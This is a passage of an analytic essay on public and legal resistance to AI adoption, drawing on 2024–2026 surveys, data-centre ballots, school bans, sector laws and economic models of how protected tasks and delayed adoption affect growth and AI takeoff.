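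AI use varied more between individuals than between tasks. The task alone explained only 11% of the variation in use, while the task and the person together explained 44%. Age, sex, race and education accounted for little of this variation. Experience with AI seems to be one cause of the differences between people. Workers whose other tasks happened to suit AI were more likely to use it for tasks that suited it less well. When use on a person's other tasks rose by 10 percentage points, their chance of using AI for a given task rose by about 5 to 7 points.

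If people apply what they learn from one task to the next, some of their current reluctance to use AI should fade even if neither AI nor the law changes. That would support the view that experience corrects most misjudgements. This reasoning applies less to a receptionist whose employer forbids her to put patients' names into a chatbot.

### More use and more worry

In June 2026, 52% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that in Pew's February survey, 40% thought AI would harm society. Sixty-seven percent did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59% did not trust companies to manage it responsibly.

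The 49% of adults who use chatbots and the 52% who are mainly concerned about AI probably overlap, though those percentages alone would allow almost no overlap. In Gallup's 2026 survey of Americans aged 14 to 29, about half used generative AI every week, about the same as the year before. Over that year, the share who felt excited about it fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. So at least a quarter of these young people used AI weekly without being excited by it.

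People can sensibly use a product they wish did not exist. A student whose classmates write essays with AI may fall behind by refusing it, though all of them might prefer that nobody used it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found this pattern with social media in a 2023 study. American college students who used TikTok wanted about $59 to give it up for four weeks while others kept using it, but on average they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to give it up. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with AI. If the result is similar, high usage is poor evidence that the public would oppose restrictions.

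Many people may also judge AI mainly by what they expect it to do to others. A nurse can find a chatbot useful for planning meals and still worry that AI will make it harder for her son to find office work. Better chatbots would not remove that worry and might make it worse.

Wide use of AI does not lead to dislike in every country. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower than in the United States in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. In South Korea, which OpenAI said that year had more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, only 16% were more concerned than excited. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* cites an international survey in which 59% of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier.

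Trust in government may explain part of the difference. In the figures Stanford collected, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country surveyed. But richer countries also tend to be more worried than fast-growing ones, and a comparison of a few dozen countries can't separate the two explanations.

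### Votes against data centres

American voters have acted on their dislike mainly by opposing data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026 by 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, and chose tighter controls in 46 of them, according to a count by the election website Ballotpedia cited in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

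*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that local voters in nine states banned data centres or halted planned ones on 3 November. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. An organiser in northern Florida said that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door.

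New York had already gone further. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. Her announcement, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, says the pause will last up to a year while officials study the effects on power, water and air. But Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order contains no fixed deadline. The order exempts projects whose applications were already complete and data centres used mainly for medicine, education, manufacturing or certain research. It also does not affect local permits. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, but Hochul had not signed it by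 August.

New York's statewide data centre moratorium halted $10 billion of development, according to the property publication Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), but did not affect the more than 130 data centres already operating in the state. Some local bans have halted even less. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for "mega data centers" when it banned them a week after the elections.

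Nationally, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* puts the figure for all of 2025 at $156 billion and reports that developers have begun to sue and have won some cases. These totals include delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, so they overstate how much computing power the country has lost.

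Politicians have noticed the opposition to data centres. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) found that 32% of earlier bills on data centres offered new or larger incentives to build them, compared with 11% in the 2026 sessions. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger rules and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Yet data centres were not among the most important issues for most voters.

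Most local opposition to data centres is about electricity bills, water and noise rather than AI itself. Votes against data centres restrict the supply of computing power, but residents can still use AI because the computers that run it may be in another state.

### School bans that cover school laptops

School districts have restricted the use of AI. In early September 2026, New York City banned it for one school year for students up to and including eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. The ban covers about 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's students, according to Gould (2026), *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*. High schools may still use approved tools for a few purposes, and there are exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. On the same day, Los Angeles suspended generative AI on school devices for all of its roughly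 378,000 students, also for a year.

Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, notes that New York and Los Angeles had already blocked ChatGPT once, within weeks of its release. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor wanted to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules. Few parents or teachers had organised to defend those bans. This time, coalitions of parents and teachers campaigned for restrictions, and in New York they forced officials to withdraw a more permissive draft. Mills Rodrigo expects organised resistance to any attempt to lift the moratoriums.

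The bans change what happens in lessons more than what students do at home. Los Angeles has installed software that blocks AI tools on school laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*), but it can't block them on a teenager's own phone. Blocking AI is also hard on school devices, because companies keep adding it to ordinary software. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) calls switching it off across a district very difficult and perhaps impossible. Because of the bans, AI companies lose some sales to schools, and children probably do more of their classwork themselves.

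### Contracts and laws that keep work for people

Some unions have won stronger protection. About 45,000 dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation. Their contract, which runs until September 2030, bars employers from introducing fully automated equipment. Ports may add partly automated cranes, but they have to hire workers to go with them. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, so when the contract ends, American dockworkers will have kept some of this technology out for almost 40 years.

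Hollywood's screenwriters won limited protections against AI after a 148-day strike in 2023. Studios can't reduce a writer's credit or pay by counting AI's output as a writer's work, and they can't force writers to use AI. Writers may use it if the studio agrees. The contract protects writers' income without keeping AI out of scripts, so both sides could gain from better tools. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and most of the office workers whose tasks AI does best don't.

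State legislatures can protect workers who have no union. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, two months after Nevada passed a similar law. Therapists in Illinois may use AI for paperwork but not for treatment decisions, and violations can carry fines of up to $10,000 each. Another Illinois law requires community colleges to use human teachers for their courses. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

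The therapy laws changed less than their wording suggests. The makers of Ash, an app sold as AI therapy, stopped offering it in Illinois. But the Associated Press reported that the laws do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies do not market as therapists although many people confide in them. A company that designs and tests a product for therapy can therefore face a ban that a general chatbot avoids, and patients who want to talk to an AI may end up using one that was not designed for therapy.

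Utah loosened a similar rule in January 2026, when it began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor signing each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and the trial excludes painkillers that are easily abused. The exception is small, because a doctor still has to write the first prescription. But rules of this kind seemed the least likely to change, and Utah changed this one without visible pressure from foreign rivals.

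### Cars with a better record than their drivers

Driverless cars are a good test of whether restrictions respond to evidence of safety. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The analysis relies largely on crash reports that American regulators require and publish. The study covers too few miles to show whether the cars prevent deaths, because American drivers cause roughly one death every 80 million miles.

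New York State still requires a human driver in self-driving cars. In January 2026, Governor Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, which has the most taxi drivers. Taxi drivers' groups opposed the plan, and she withdrew it the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo could test its cars in the city only with a trained employee behind the wheel, so New Yorkers could not ride in the driverless service it already sold in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

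Unions do not always win. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks, as the Teamsters union wanted, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. State officials have mostly based restrictions on companies' conduct. Waymo kept expanding, while officials suspended its rival Cruise's permits in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company failed to tell regulators the whole story.

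Rules motivated by caution should loosen as evidence accumulates. California's rules look cautious by that test, while New York's look more like protection for drivers. Protecting drivers may be defensible, because many New York taxi owners went deeply into debt to buy their licences, and a robotaxi service would reduce the value of those licences.

### Reading mammograms in Sweden and elsewhere

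Breast cancer screening is one of the few uses of AI backed by strong evidence from a large randomised trial. In Sweden, as in most of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. From 2021, researchers assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to either this standard method or one in which AI scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the scans with low scores, two read those with the highest, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

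Early results showed that the AI method cut the number of readings by 44%. In the final results, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI was at least as good as the standard method, which is what it was designed to test.

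Some screening programmes adopted AI without waiting for the Swedish trial's results. The Danish capital region began using it in 2021, and a large Stockholm hospital replaced one of its two human readers with AI in 2023. Britain has been slower. In February 2025 its government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites, and its programme kept two human readers as the standard in the meantime. Britain has a reason to run its own trial, since the Swedish one tested a single product with one country's radiologists, but it will probably take several years. The Swedish trial took almost five, partly because researchers had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer between screenings. Developers release new versions of this software much more often, so hospitals will usually be choosing a version that no long trial has tested.

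German rules require two doctors to read each mammogram. In a study of about 460,000 German women, published in 2025, radiologists who used AI found 17.6% more cancers than those who did not. But as long as the rule remains, clinics can use AI to find more cancers but not to manage with fewer doctors. American clinics gain little from the Swedish method because usually only one radiologist reads each scan there.

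Most of the resistance in this case comes from rules and procedures, and patients show little sign of fear or prejudice. AI improves doctors' work long before it reduces the number of doctors needed.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious law on AI, and legislators have already delayed much of it. The Act requires companies to assess risks, keep records and allow human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most of these requirements were due to begin in August 2026.

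An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready. Businesses had also lobbied hard for a delay, and European politicians worried about falling behind the United States and China.

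The postponement is evidence against the idea that regulation only gets stricter, because legislators loosened a rule before any company had to obey it. They did not repeal it, however, and the same amendment banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people. Companies gained 12 to 16 months to deploy high-risk systems with fewer duties, but they still have to plan for rules that will probably take effect.

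### Which view the record favours

The record of AI use up to December 2026 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account best. People tried AI quickly, but few firms reorganised around it, and the measured gains are still small. The pace of growth fits less well with a forecast that adoption will take decades. The share of working hours in which people used AI grew by about half in under two years. If it kept growing at that rate, AI would help with half of all working hours by about the end of 2034. Growth might well slow before then, as it does on any S-curve, but AI agents increasingly work unsupervised, and a survey of people's hours will miss much of what they do.

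The view that large gains overcome resistance has mixed support. Utah, California and the European Union all loosened or rejected restrictions, and competition clearly influenced the Europeans. But voters in dozens of American towns turned down some of the richest companies in the world. None of these decisions involved giving up a large share of anyone's income, so the claim about tenfold gains remains untested.

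The strongest support for the third view, that the decisive steps need no public adoption, is that none of the school bans, union contracts, therapy laws or driving rules limits how an AI company uses its own systems for research. Only the opposition to data centres affects AI development, and its effect depends on whether companies can build elsewhere. Nearly all of these cases are American, and they are almost no guide to China, where public opposition would have to take other forms.

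The restrictions are also too new for anyone to know how long they will last. The school bans in New York City and Los Angeles, New York State's pause on permits, and a moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, are due to end or come up for review around the middle of 2027. In 2023 the two school districts reversed their positions within months. If officials renew these rules even though nothing has gone wrong in the meantime, that will be the first good evidence of a ratchet in AI.

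## What resistance does to the speed of a takeoff

Lasting rules that reserve some jobs for people would limit how far the economy can grow, however capable AI becomes. An AI company could still keep improving its systems as long as it can pay for researchers, chips and electricity. Resistance therefore slows a takeoff in capability only if it cuts off one of these or deprives developers of experience they need.

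### How protected tasks cap output

A protected task is one that law, custom or preference reserves for humans although AI could do it. If a human inspector has to approve every building plan, builders can start only as many houses as the inspectors approve, even if AI architects can design a million a day.

Erdil and Besiroglu analyse such bottlenecks with a standard formula for an economy's output. It has a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When one kind becomes twice as expensive relative to the rest, buyers cut its relative quantity by about 29% if the elasticity is 1/2, and by about 21% if it is 1/3. The formula is:

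Y = A × (average of xʳ over all tasks)^(1/r)

Y is output, A is the general level of productivity, and x is the amount of work that goes into each task. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), so r is −1 for an elasticity of 1/2 and −2 for an elasticity of 1/3.

Suppose AI does every task except a protected share f, and does so in unlimited quantities. Because r is negative, a huge x raised to the power r is almost zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. If all the workers move to the protected tasks, each of those gets 1/f times as much labour as before. The most that output can rise is then a factor of:

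f^(1/r − 1)

If a tenth of tasks are protected and the elasticity is 1/2, output can rise to at most 100 times its present level. Unlimited AI in the other tasks raises output tenfold, and moving workers into the protected tasks raises it another tenfold.

| Protected share | Elasticity | Largest rise in output | Yearly growth over 10 years | Yearly growth over 20 years | Largest rise if workers can't move |
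|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/2 | 100 times | 58% | 26% | 10 times |
| 25% | 1/2 | 16 times | 32% | 15% | 4 times |
| 10% | 1/3 | 32 times | 41% | 19% | 3 times |
| 25% | 1/3 | 8 times | 23% | 11% | 2 times |

The yearly figures are based on the assumption that workers can move, and they exclude the roughly 3% a year that the world economy grows anyway. Average growth passes the 30% threshold for explosive growth in three of the four cases if the change takes ten years, but in none of them if it takes 20. Slow adoption can therefore prevent explosive growth even where the cap is high.

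Averages can hide a few very fast years, however, and Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if it reaches 30% in even one year. For the bottom row, if AI took over an equal number of tasks each year for ten years, growth would start at 12% and reach 48% in the last year, because each new task relieves a tighter bottleneck. If the same change took 20 years, growth would peak at only 23% in the final year.

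Erdil and Besiroglu assess the case in the bottom row twice. If distrust of AI keeps a quarter of tasks human and the elasticity is about 1/3, they think it "quite plausible" that this blocks explosive growth. When they discuss customers who prefer human service, they say a roughly tenfold rise is still possible with the same two numbers, which would be explosive if it took less than a decade. Both assessments can be right because they depend on how long the change takes.

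They consider both numbers pessimistic. With their own figures, 5% to 10% of tasks and an elasticity of about 0.7, output could rise more than a thousandfold. They also cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for how easily American businesses substitute machines for labour. Those estimates come from an economy in which people still do most of the work, so they may not hold in one where machines do nearly everything. The cap is so sensitive to the elasticity that nobody can yet say whether protecting a tenth of tasks would limit growth to a factor of 32 or of several thousand.

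### How much work the law might protect

About a fifth of American workers hold an occupational licence. If the law reserved all their tasks for licence holders, the protected share would be close to the 25% in the table. But some of those tasks, such as a nurse's paperwork, need no licence, so existing law probably protects a much smaller share.

Licences also restrict who can enter a profession. The eightfold rise in the bottom row depends on displaced workers moving into protected jobs, and a redundant accountant cannot become a surgeon within a year. If nobody could move, output would only double over a decade, growing about 7% a year. These entry rules could therefore limit growth more than restrictions on what AI may do.

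The same formula implies that protection would become more valuable to the people who have it. As automated goods became almost free, nearly all spending would go to protected work. Doctors, judges and inspectors would have far more to lose from repeal than they do today, and more money to oppose it.

The formula leaves out several things that would change these figures. AI needs chips and power, so its supply will be limited. If it added only nine times the present amount of work to every task, output could rise at most tenfold even with no protected tasks. But AI could also help people do protected work faster. If doctors and everyone else in protected jobs became three times as productive, the eightfold cap would become 24-fold. The formula also leaves out new kinds of work. Finally, it covers only output as statisticians measure it. Erdil and Besiroglu note that chip production, energy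 use or military strength could still grow explosively under a low cap.

### Bottlenecks that exist without any law

Some economists expect slow growth even if nobody resists AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production is a chain of tasks limited by its weakest links. Computers can do some mathematics instantly, for example, but people still have to decide which calculation to do. In his account, growth would accelerate only after AI had taken over the vast majority of such links.

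In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that on individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation has mattered mainly because it moves tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says Jones and Tonetti's work implies that AI will make output only 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% a year, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by then, attributes the difference to when each side expects automation to happen.

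A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows growth to accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Better AI can remove the links Jones has in mind, but not a legal requirement. If most of the remaining links were legal requirements, even economists who agreed with Davidson about the technology would have to expect slower growth.

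### Revenue and investment

Blocked deployment can slow research most directly through lost sales. In presenting its GATE model, Epoch AI says it expects investment to fall when returns are uncertain, so even the possibility of a ban could reduce investment somewhat.

AI companies depend on their customers more than they used to. In late 2025 Anthropic projected a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, so investors were paying for much of its research. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. It also had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, growing fourfold a year. The reserve would cover about three years of computing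 at the third-quarter rate, but little more than one year if spending kept quadrupling annually.

Revenue has grown so fast that even a large loss of customers would cause only a short delay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August. At that pace, losing half of all sales would set the two companies back by four to five months. By the end of October, Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was $81 billion. A ban would cause a longer delay if it closed so many markets that sales stopped growing, but bans on AI in therapy or in schools are far too narrow to do that.

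The companies have also promised to spend money they have not yet earned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. That is about 11 years of revenue at the October rate. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel 70%, by value, of the $630 billion in computing contracts it had disclosed a little earlier. It would still owe the money on those it could not cancel if customers or governments turned against AI.

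An unexpected drop in demand could therefore do far more damage than the lost sales alone. *Toward a new AI winter?* models how excessive investment produces booms and busts, and warns that regulation, disillusionment or stagnation could turn a boom into an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. The paper compares its model with trading in digital collectibles, so it provides little evidence about how likely a slump in AI is. If a developer went bankrupt, another developer or a government could buy its chips cheaply and carry on, so a crash might hurt shareholders more than it slowed research.

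Politicians can also target investment directly. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres in June, and that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving a public fund half the shares of the largest AI companies. A single important customer can also threaten a company's revenue. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Anthropic had resisted first, by refusing to give the military unrestricted use of its models.

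### Data centres and electricity

Opposition to data centres affects AI research and deployment alike, because both run on the same chips. American voters showed this opposition in dozens of local ballots in 2026. OpenAI's data centres could draw about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about as much as 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity supports the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

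The supply of AI computing power has been growing quickly enough to make up for many cancelled projects. Epoch AI's figures show the computing capacity of AI chips growing 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, if opponents somehow kept half of all capacity from coming into use, they would set the total back by about nine months. But a long freeze on new sites or grid connections would stop the growth, so the delay would lengthen for as long as the freeze lasted.

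Leading developers could also take computing power from other users. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier (most advanced) models. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so a shortage would raise prices for everyone, but the richest laboratories could outbid most other users.

Refusing to use AI frees computing power for someone else, because demand exceeds supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand. If hospitals stopped using AI tomorrow, other customers would take up the capacity within weeks, or the developer could use it for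 research. Refusal would leave chips idle only once supply had caught up with demand.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, ranks the obstacles facing Anthropic in much the same way. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, he names computing power and energy as the biggest hurdles, followed by the need to keep users' trust. He does not regard regulation as a hurdle in itself.

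### Learning from use, and talent

Blocking deployment could also deprive developers of the experience from real use that Narayanan and Kapoor think they need. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which using machines for a task produces data that makes the machines better at it. If some tasks can easily replace others, capital may flow to the tasks with the most data, which then produce still more, and automation may remain limited to a few tasks. If every task is needed, the economy eventually automates all of them. A ban would interrupt this spread to every task, because developers can't collect data on work that AI is not allowed to do.

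Resistance in a few professions could leave AI weak at medicine or teaching without slowing it elsewhere. The number of Anthropic customers paying more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to the 11,900 reported in its 2026 filing, so the company can observe many kinds of work even if some professions stay closed. Contracts often forbid developers to train on a customer's data, but developers still learn from complaints and requests where a product fails.

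AI models still have plenty to learn about office work. In November Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. If models need experience that tests don't provide to do ordinary office work, a broad refusal by employers to use them would hold back their capabilities more than a ban in one profession would. But AI companies can give models practice in their own offices, which already have most of what the companies need for research.

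Public hostility might also discourage people from working on AI, though there is little sign of this in hiring so far. Estimates suggest that OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's about threefold. A company whose AI already leads a quarter of its research may also need fewer new recruits. Losing a few of the people who choose problems and judge results would probably matter more than losing many who write code.

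### Whether delay stores up a jump

If resistance does hold AI back, progress might be faster once the resistance ends. The unused potential that builds up during a delay is known as an overhang. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would have about 120 times as much of it as before the ban. They could immediately train much larger models, and society would have less time to get used to each new ability than if progress had been steady.

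Heninger's *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, looks for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn mainly from a database with 135 entries and a collection of 21 case studies. He looked for a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason, such as war or regulation, followed by a burst of progress back to the old trend because an important input had improved in the meantime. He found no good example.

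The land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, but it still fell short of the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people had much reason to spend money on the record, so a similar gap might close sooner in a more valuable field.

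Progress in optical cables paused and then recovered rapidly, which looks more like the predicted pattern, but the pause had a technical cause. Engineers needed three improvements at once to make the next generation work. The American prohibition of alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, was a real ban, and industry in general improved while it lasted. Heninger could not find figures for the cost of making drinks before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

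He offers several explanations. Temporary bans tend to last, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when it is due to expire, while the industry has become poorer and weaker. When officials do lift a ban, they often keep some of its restrictions. A ban also discourages investors and students, and although the investors may return quickly, the students may have chosen other careers by then. The input that the technology depends on may also improve more slowly. AI developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so a halt to AI would reduce the money available for better ones, whereas makers of very fast cars buy almost none of the world's jet engines. The costs of nuclear power rose after years of decline, and even its supporters hope at best to get the old prices back, not the far lower ones that the early trend would have led to by now.

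The search is good evidence that a complete pause followed by a complete reversal is rare. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after such a reversal, because if governments rarely lift a ban fully, few graphs can show the result. AI also no longer depends on hype alone. Investors who left during a ban would remember that two companies had been earning well over $100 billion a year between them. If a ban stopped only the training of new models, people would keep using existing ones, so chipmakers would still have customers and a reason to improve their products.

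### When the ban covers use but not research

Most of the resistance described so far has targeted the use of AI, leaving researchers and chipmakers free to continue their work. Heninger's points about investors, students and inputs therefore mostly do not apply. Only his point that bans tend to last fully applies, which means the potential might build up for a long time without anyone releasing it.

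American television provides a precedent for lifting a restriction on use. In September 1948 regulators stopped granting licences for new stations while they worked out how to prevent interference between channels. The freeze lasted until April 1952 and held the country to 108 stations, although manufacturers kept improving their equipment and selling sets. By 1955 there were more than 400 stations. But the regulators had always intended to lift the freeze, and nobody's profession depended on keeping it.

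If resistance held down the use of AI for a decade and then collapsed, growth could then be faster than it would have been without any resistance. An eightfold rise in output takes growth of 23% a year over ten years, but 100% a year over three. Physical limits would probably prevent growth that fast. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China, the best-known case of rapid catch-up, sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of around 15%. Companies would still have to build factories and robots, and reorganise their work around them. The jump would be sharpest where adoption needs only software and permission, as with legal advice or medical prescriptions.

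### The gap between the best AI and its users

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, which can be used to measure how far an institution's AI lags behind the best available. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an institution using three-year-old AI would be about 42 points behind. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best score rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, so a three-year lag then meant a gap of about 24 points.

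The actual scores give a slightly larger gap. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and was roughly level with the best models at the end of that year. By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 174, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A hospital that approved GPT-4 in late 2023 and nothing since would be 48 points behind. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI changed its method in November.

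The 42-point gap is about one and a half times the rise in Claude's best score between March 2024 and early 2026, from about 127 to 155. Over the same period, the software tasks Claude could complete lengthened from four minutes to 12 hours. But the index measures performance on tests, and Epoch AI's office experiment suggests that practical usefulness has risen less. The gap also covers only models that the public can use, so the gap between a hospital and an AI company's own researchers is probably larger.

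A hospital that stays with one approved model falls another 14 points behind every year. It can close the gap in a day by switching to the newest model, without using the versions in between. But its staff would then have to learn in a few months what colleagues elsewhere had learned over several years, including which mistakes the system makes. This is the strongest reason to expect an overhang from slow adoption.

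### What would settle the matter

The size of the cap depends on whether people can find substitutes for protected work when everything else becomes cheap. Law may provide an early test. If AI makes preparing a lawsuit almost free while judges remain human, people might file many more cases and wait years for a hearing. That would mean judges are a bottleneck and the elasticity of substitution is low. If most people instead settle their disputes privately with an AI arbitrator, the elasticity is much higher, and requiring human judges would cost the economy little.

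A serious fall in AI companies' revenue or share prices would test how much AI development depends on deployment. If Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year through a slump of two or three years, that would suggest research doesn't depend much on public adoption. If the rise slowed within a year or so, refusing to buy AI would be a more powerful form of resistance than it now appears.

Evidence about overhang could come sooner if New York and Los Angeles lift their school moratoriums in 2027. Researchers could then compare those schools with similar ones that never banned AI, and measure how long teachers take to catch up in how they use AI as well as in whether they have it. If teachers catch up within a few months, that would suggest that adoption jumps after a delay ends, while a gap of several years would suggest that schools make up little of the lost time.

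## How resistance changes the risks of deployment

Resistance to AI can lower some dangers while raising others. People who resist AI often hope to make it safer, and sometimes they succeed. A hospital that waits for trial results may avoid a faulty system, and a school that bans chatbots may get its pupils to write for themselves. But a tax office that refuses AI doesn't stop fraudsters from using it.

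### What caution protects

When a system spreads slowly, people can find its faults before many of them depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman base their case for gradual adoption on this. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Businesses that used other security software kept working. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so a fault should show up on a few machines first.

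Caution also preserves skills people need when a system fails. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Reliance on the software would probably cause this kind of decline, though other things may also have changed in the meantime.

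A person in a critical post can stop a machine's mistake from spreading. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve many more, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. But Petrov had the knowledge and the nerve to disagree with the machine, and requiring a human signature doesn't give people either one. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them.

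Keeping work for people may also protect the political influence that Besiroglu thought workers might lose. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need their labour and taxes. Reserving some tasks for people would preserve some of this influence, but if a society reserved only the work of doctors and judges, everyone else would have little.

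Public worry about AI also gives politicians a reason to pass rules that companies dislike. Governor Newsom of California vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024, but the next year he signed a milder one that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Careless users and replaceable suppliers

People who refuse AI out of caution probably would not have misused it. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes a wave of AI-assisted attacks that began in September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers combined software originally meant for authorised tests of an organisation's defences with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with access bought from illegal resellers. The software works faster and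 searches more thoroughly than a human attacker, but it exploits only familiar weaknesses. The NCSC said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Public hostility to AI neither restrained nor created these attackers. Suppose 1,000 organisations use an AI system and ten of them use it for attacks. If half the others give it up, the attackers' share of users rises from 1% to about 2%, but there are still ten of them. The danger grows only if the organisations that gave it up had been using it to protect someone, for example by finding security flaws before criminals did.

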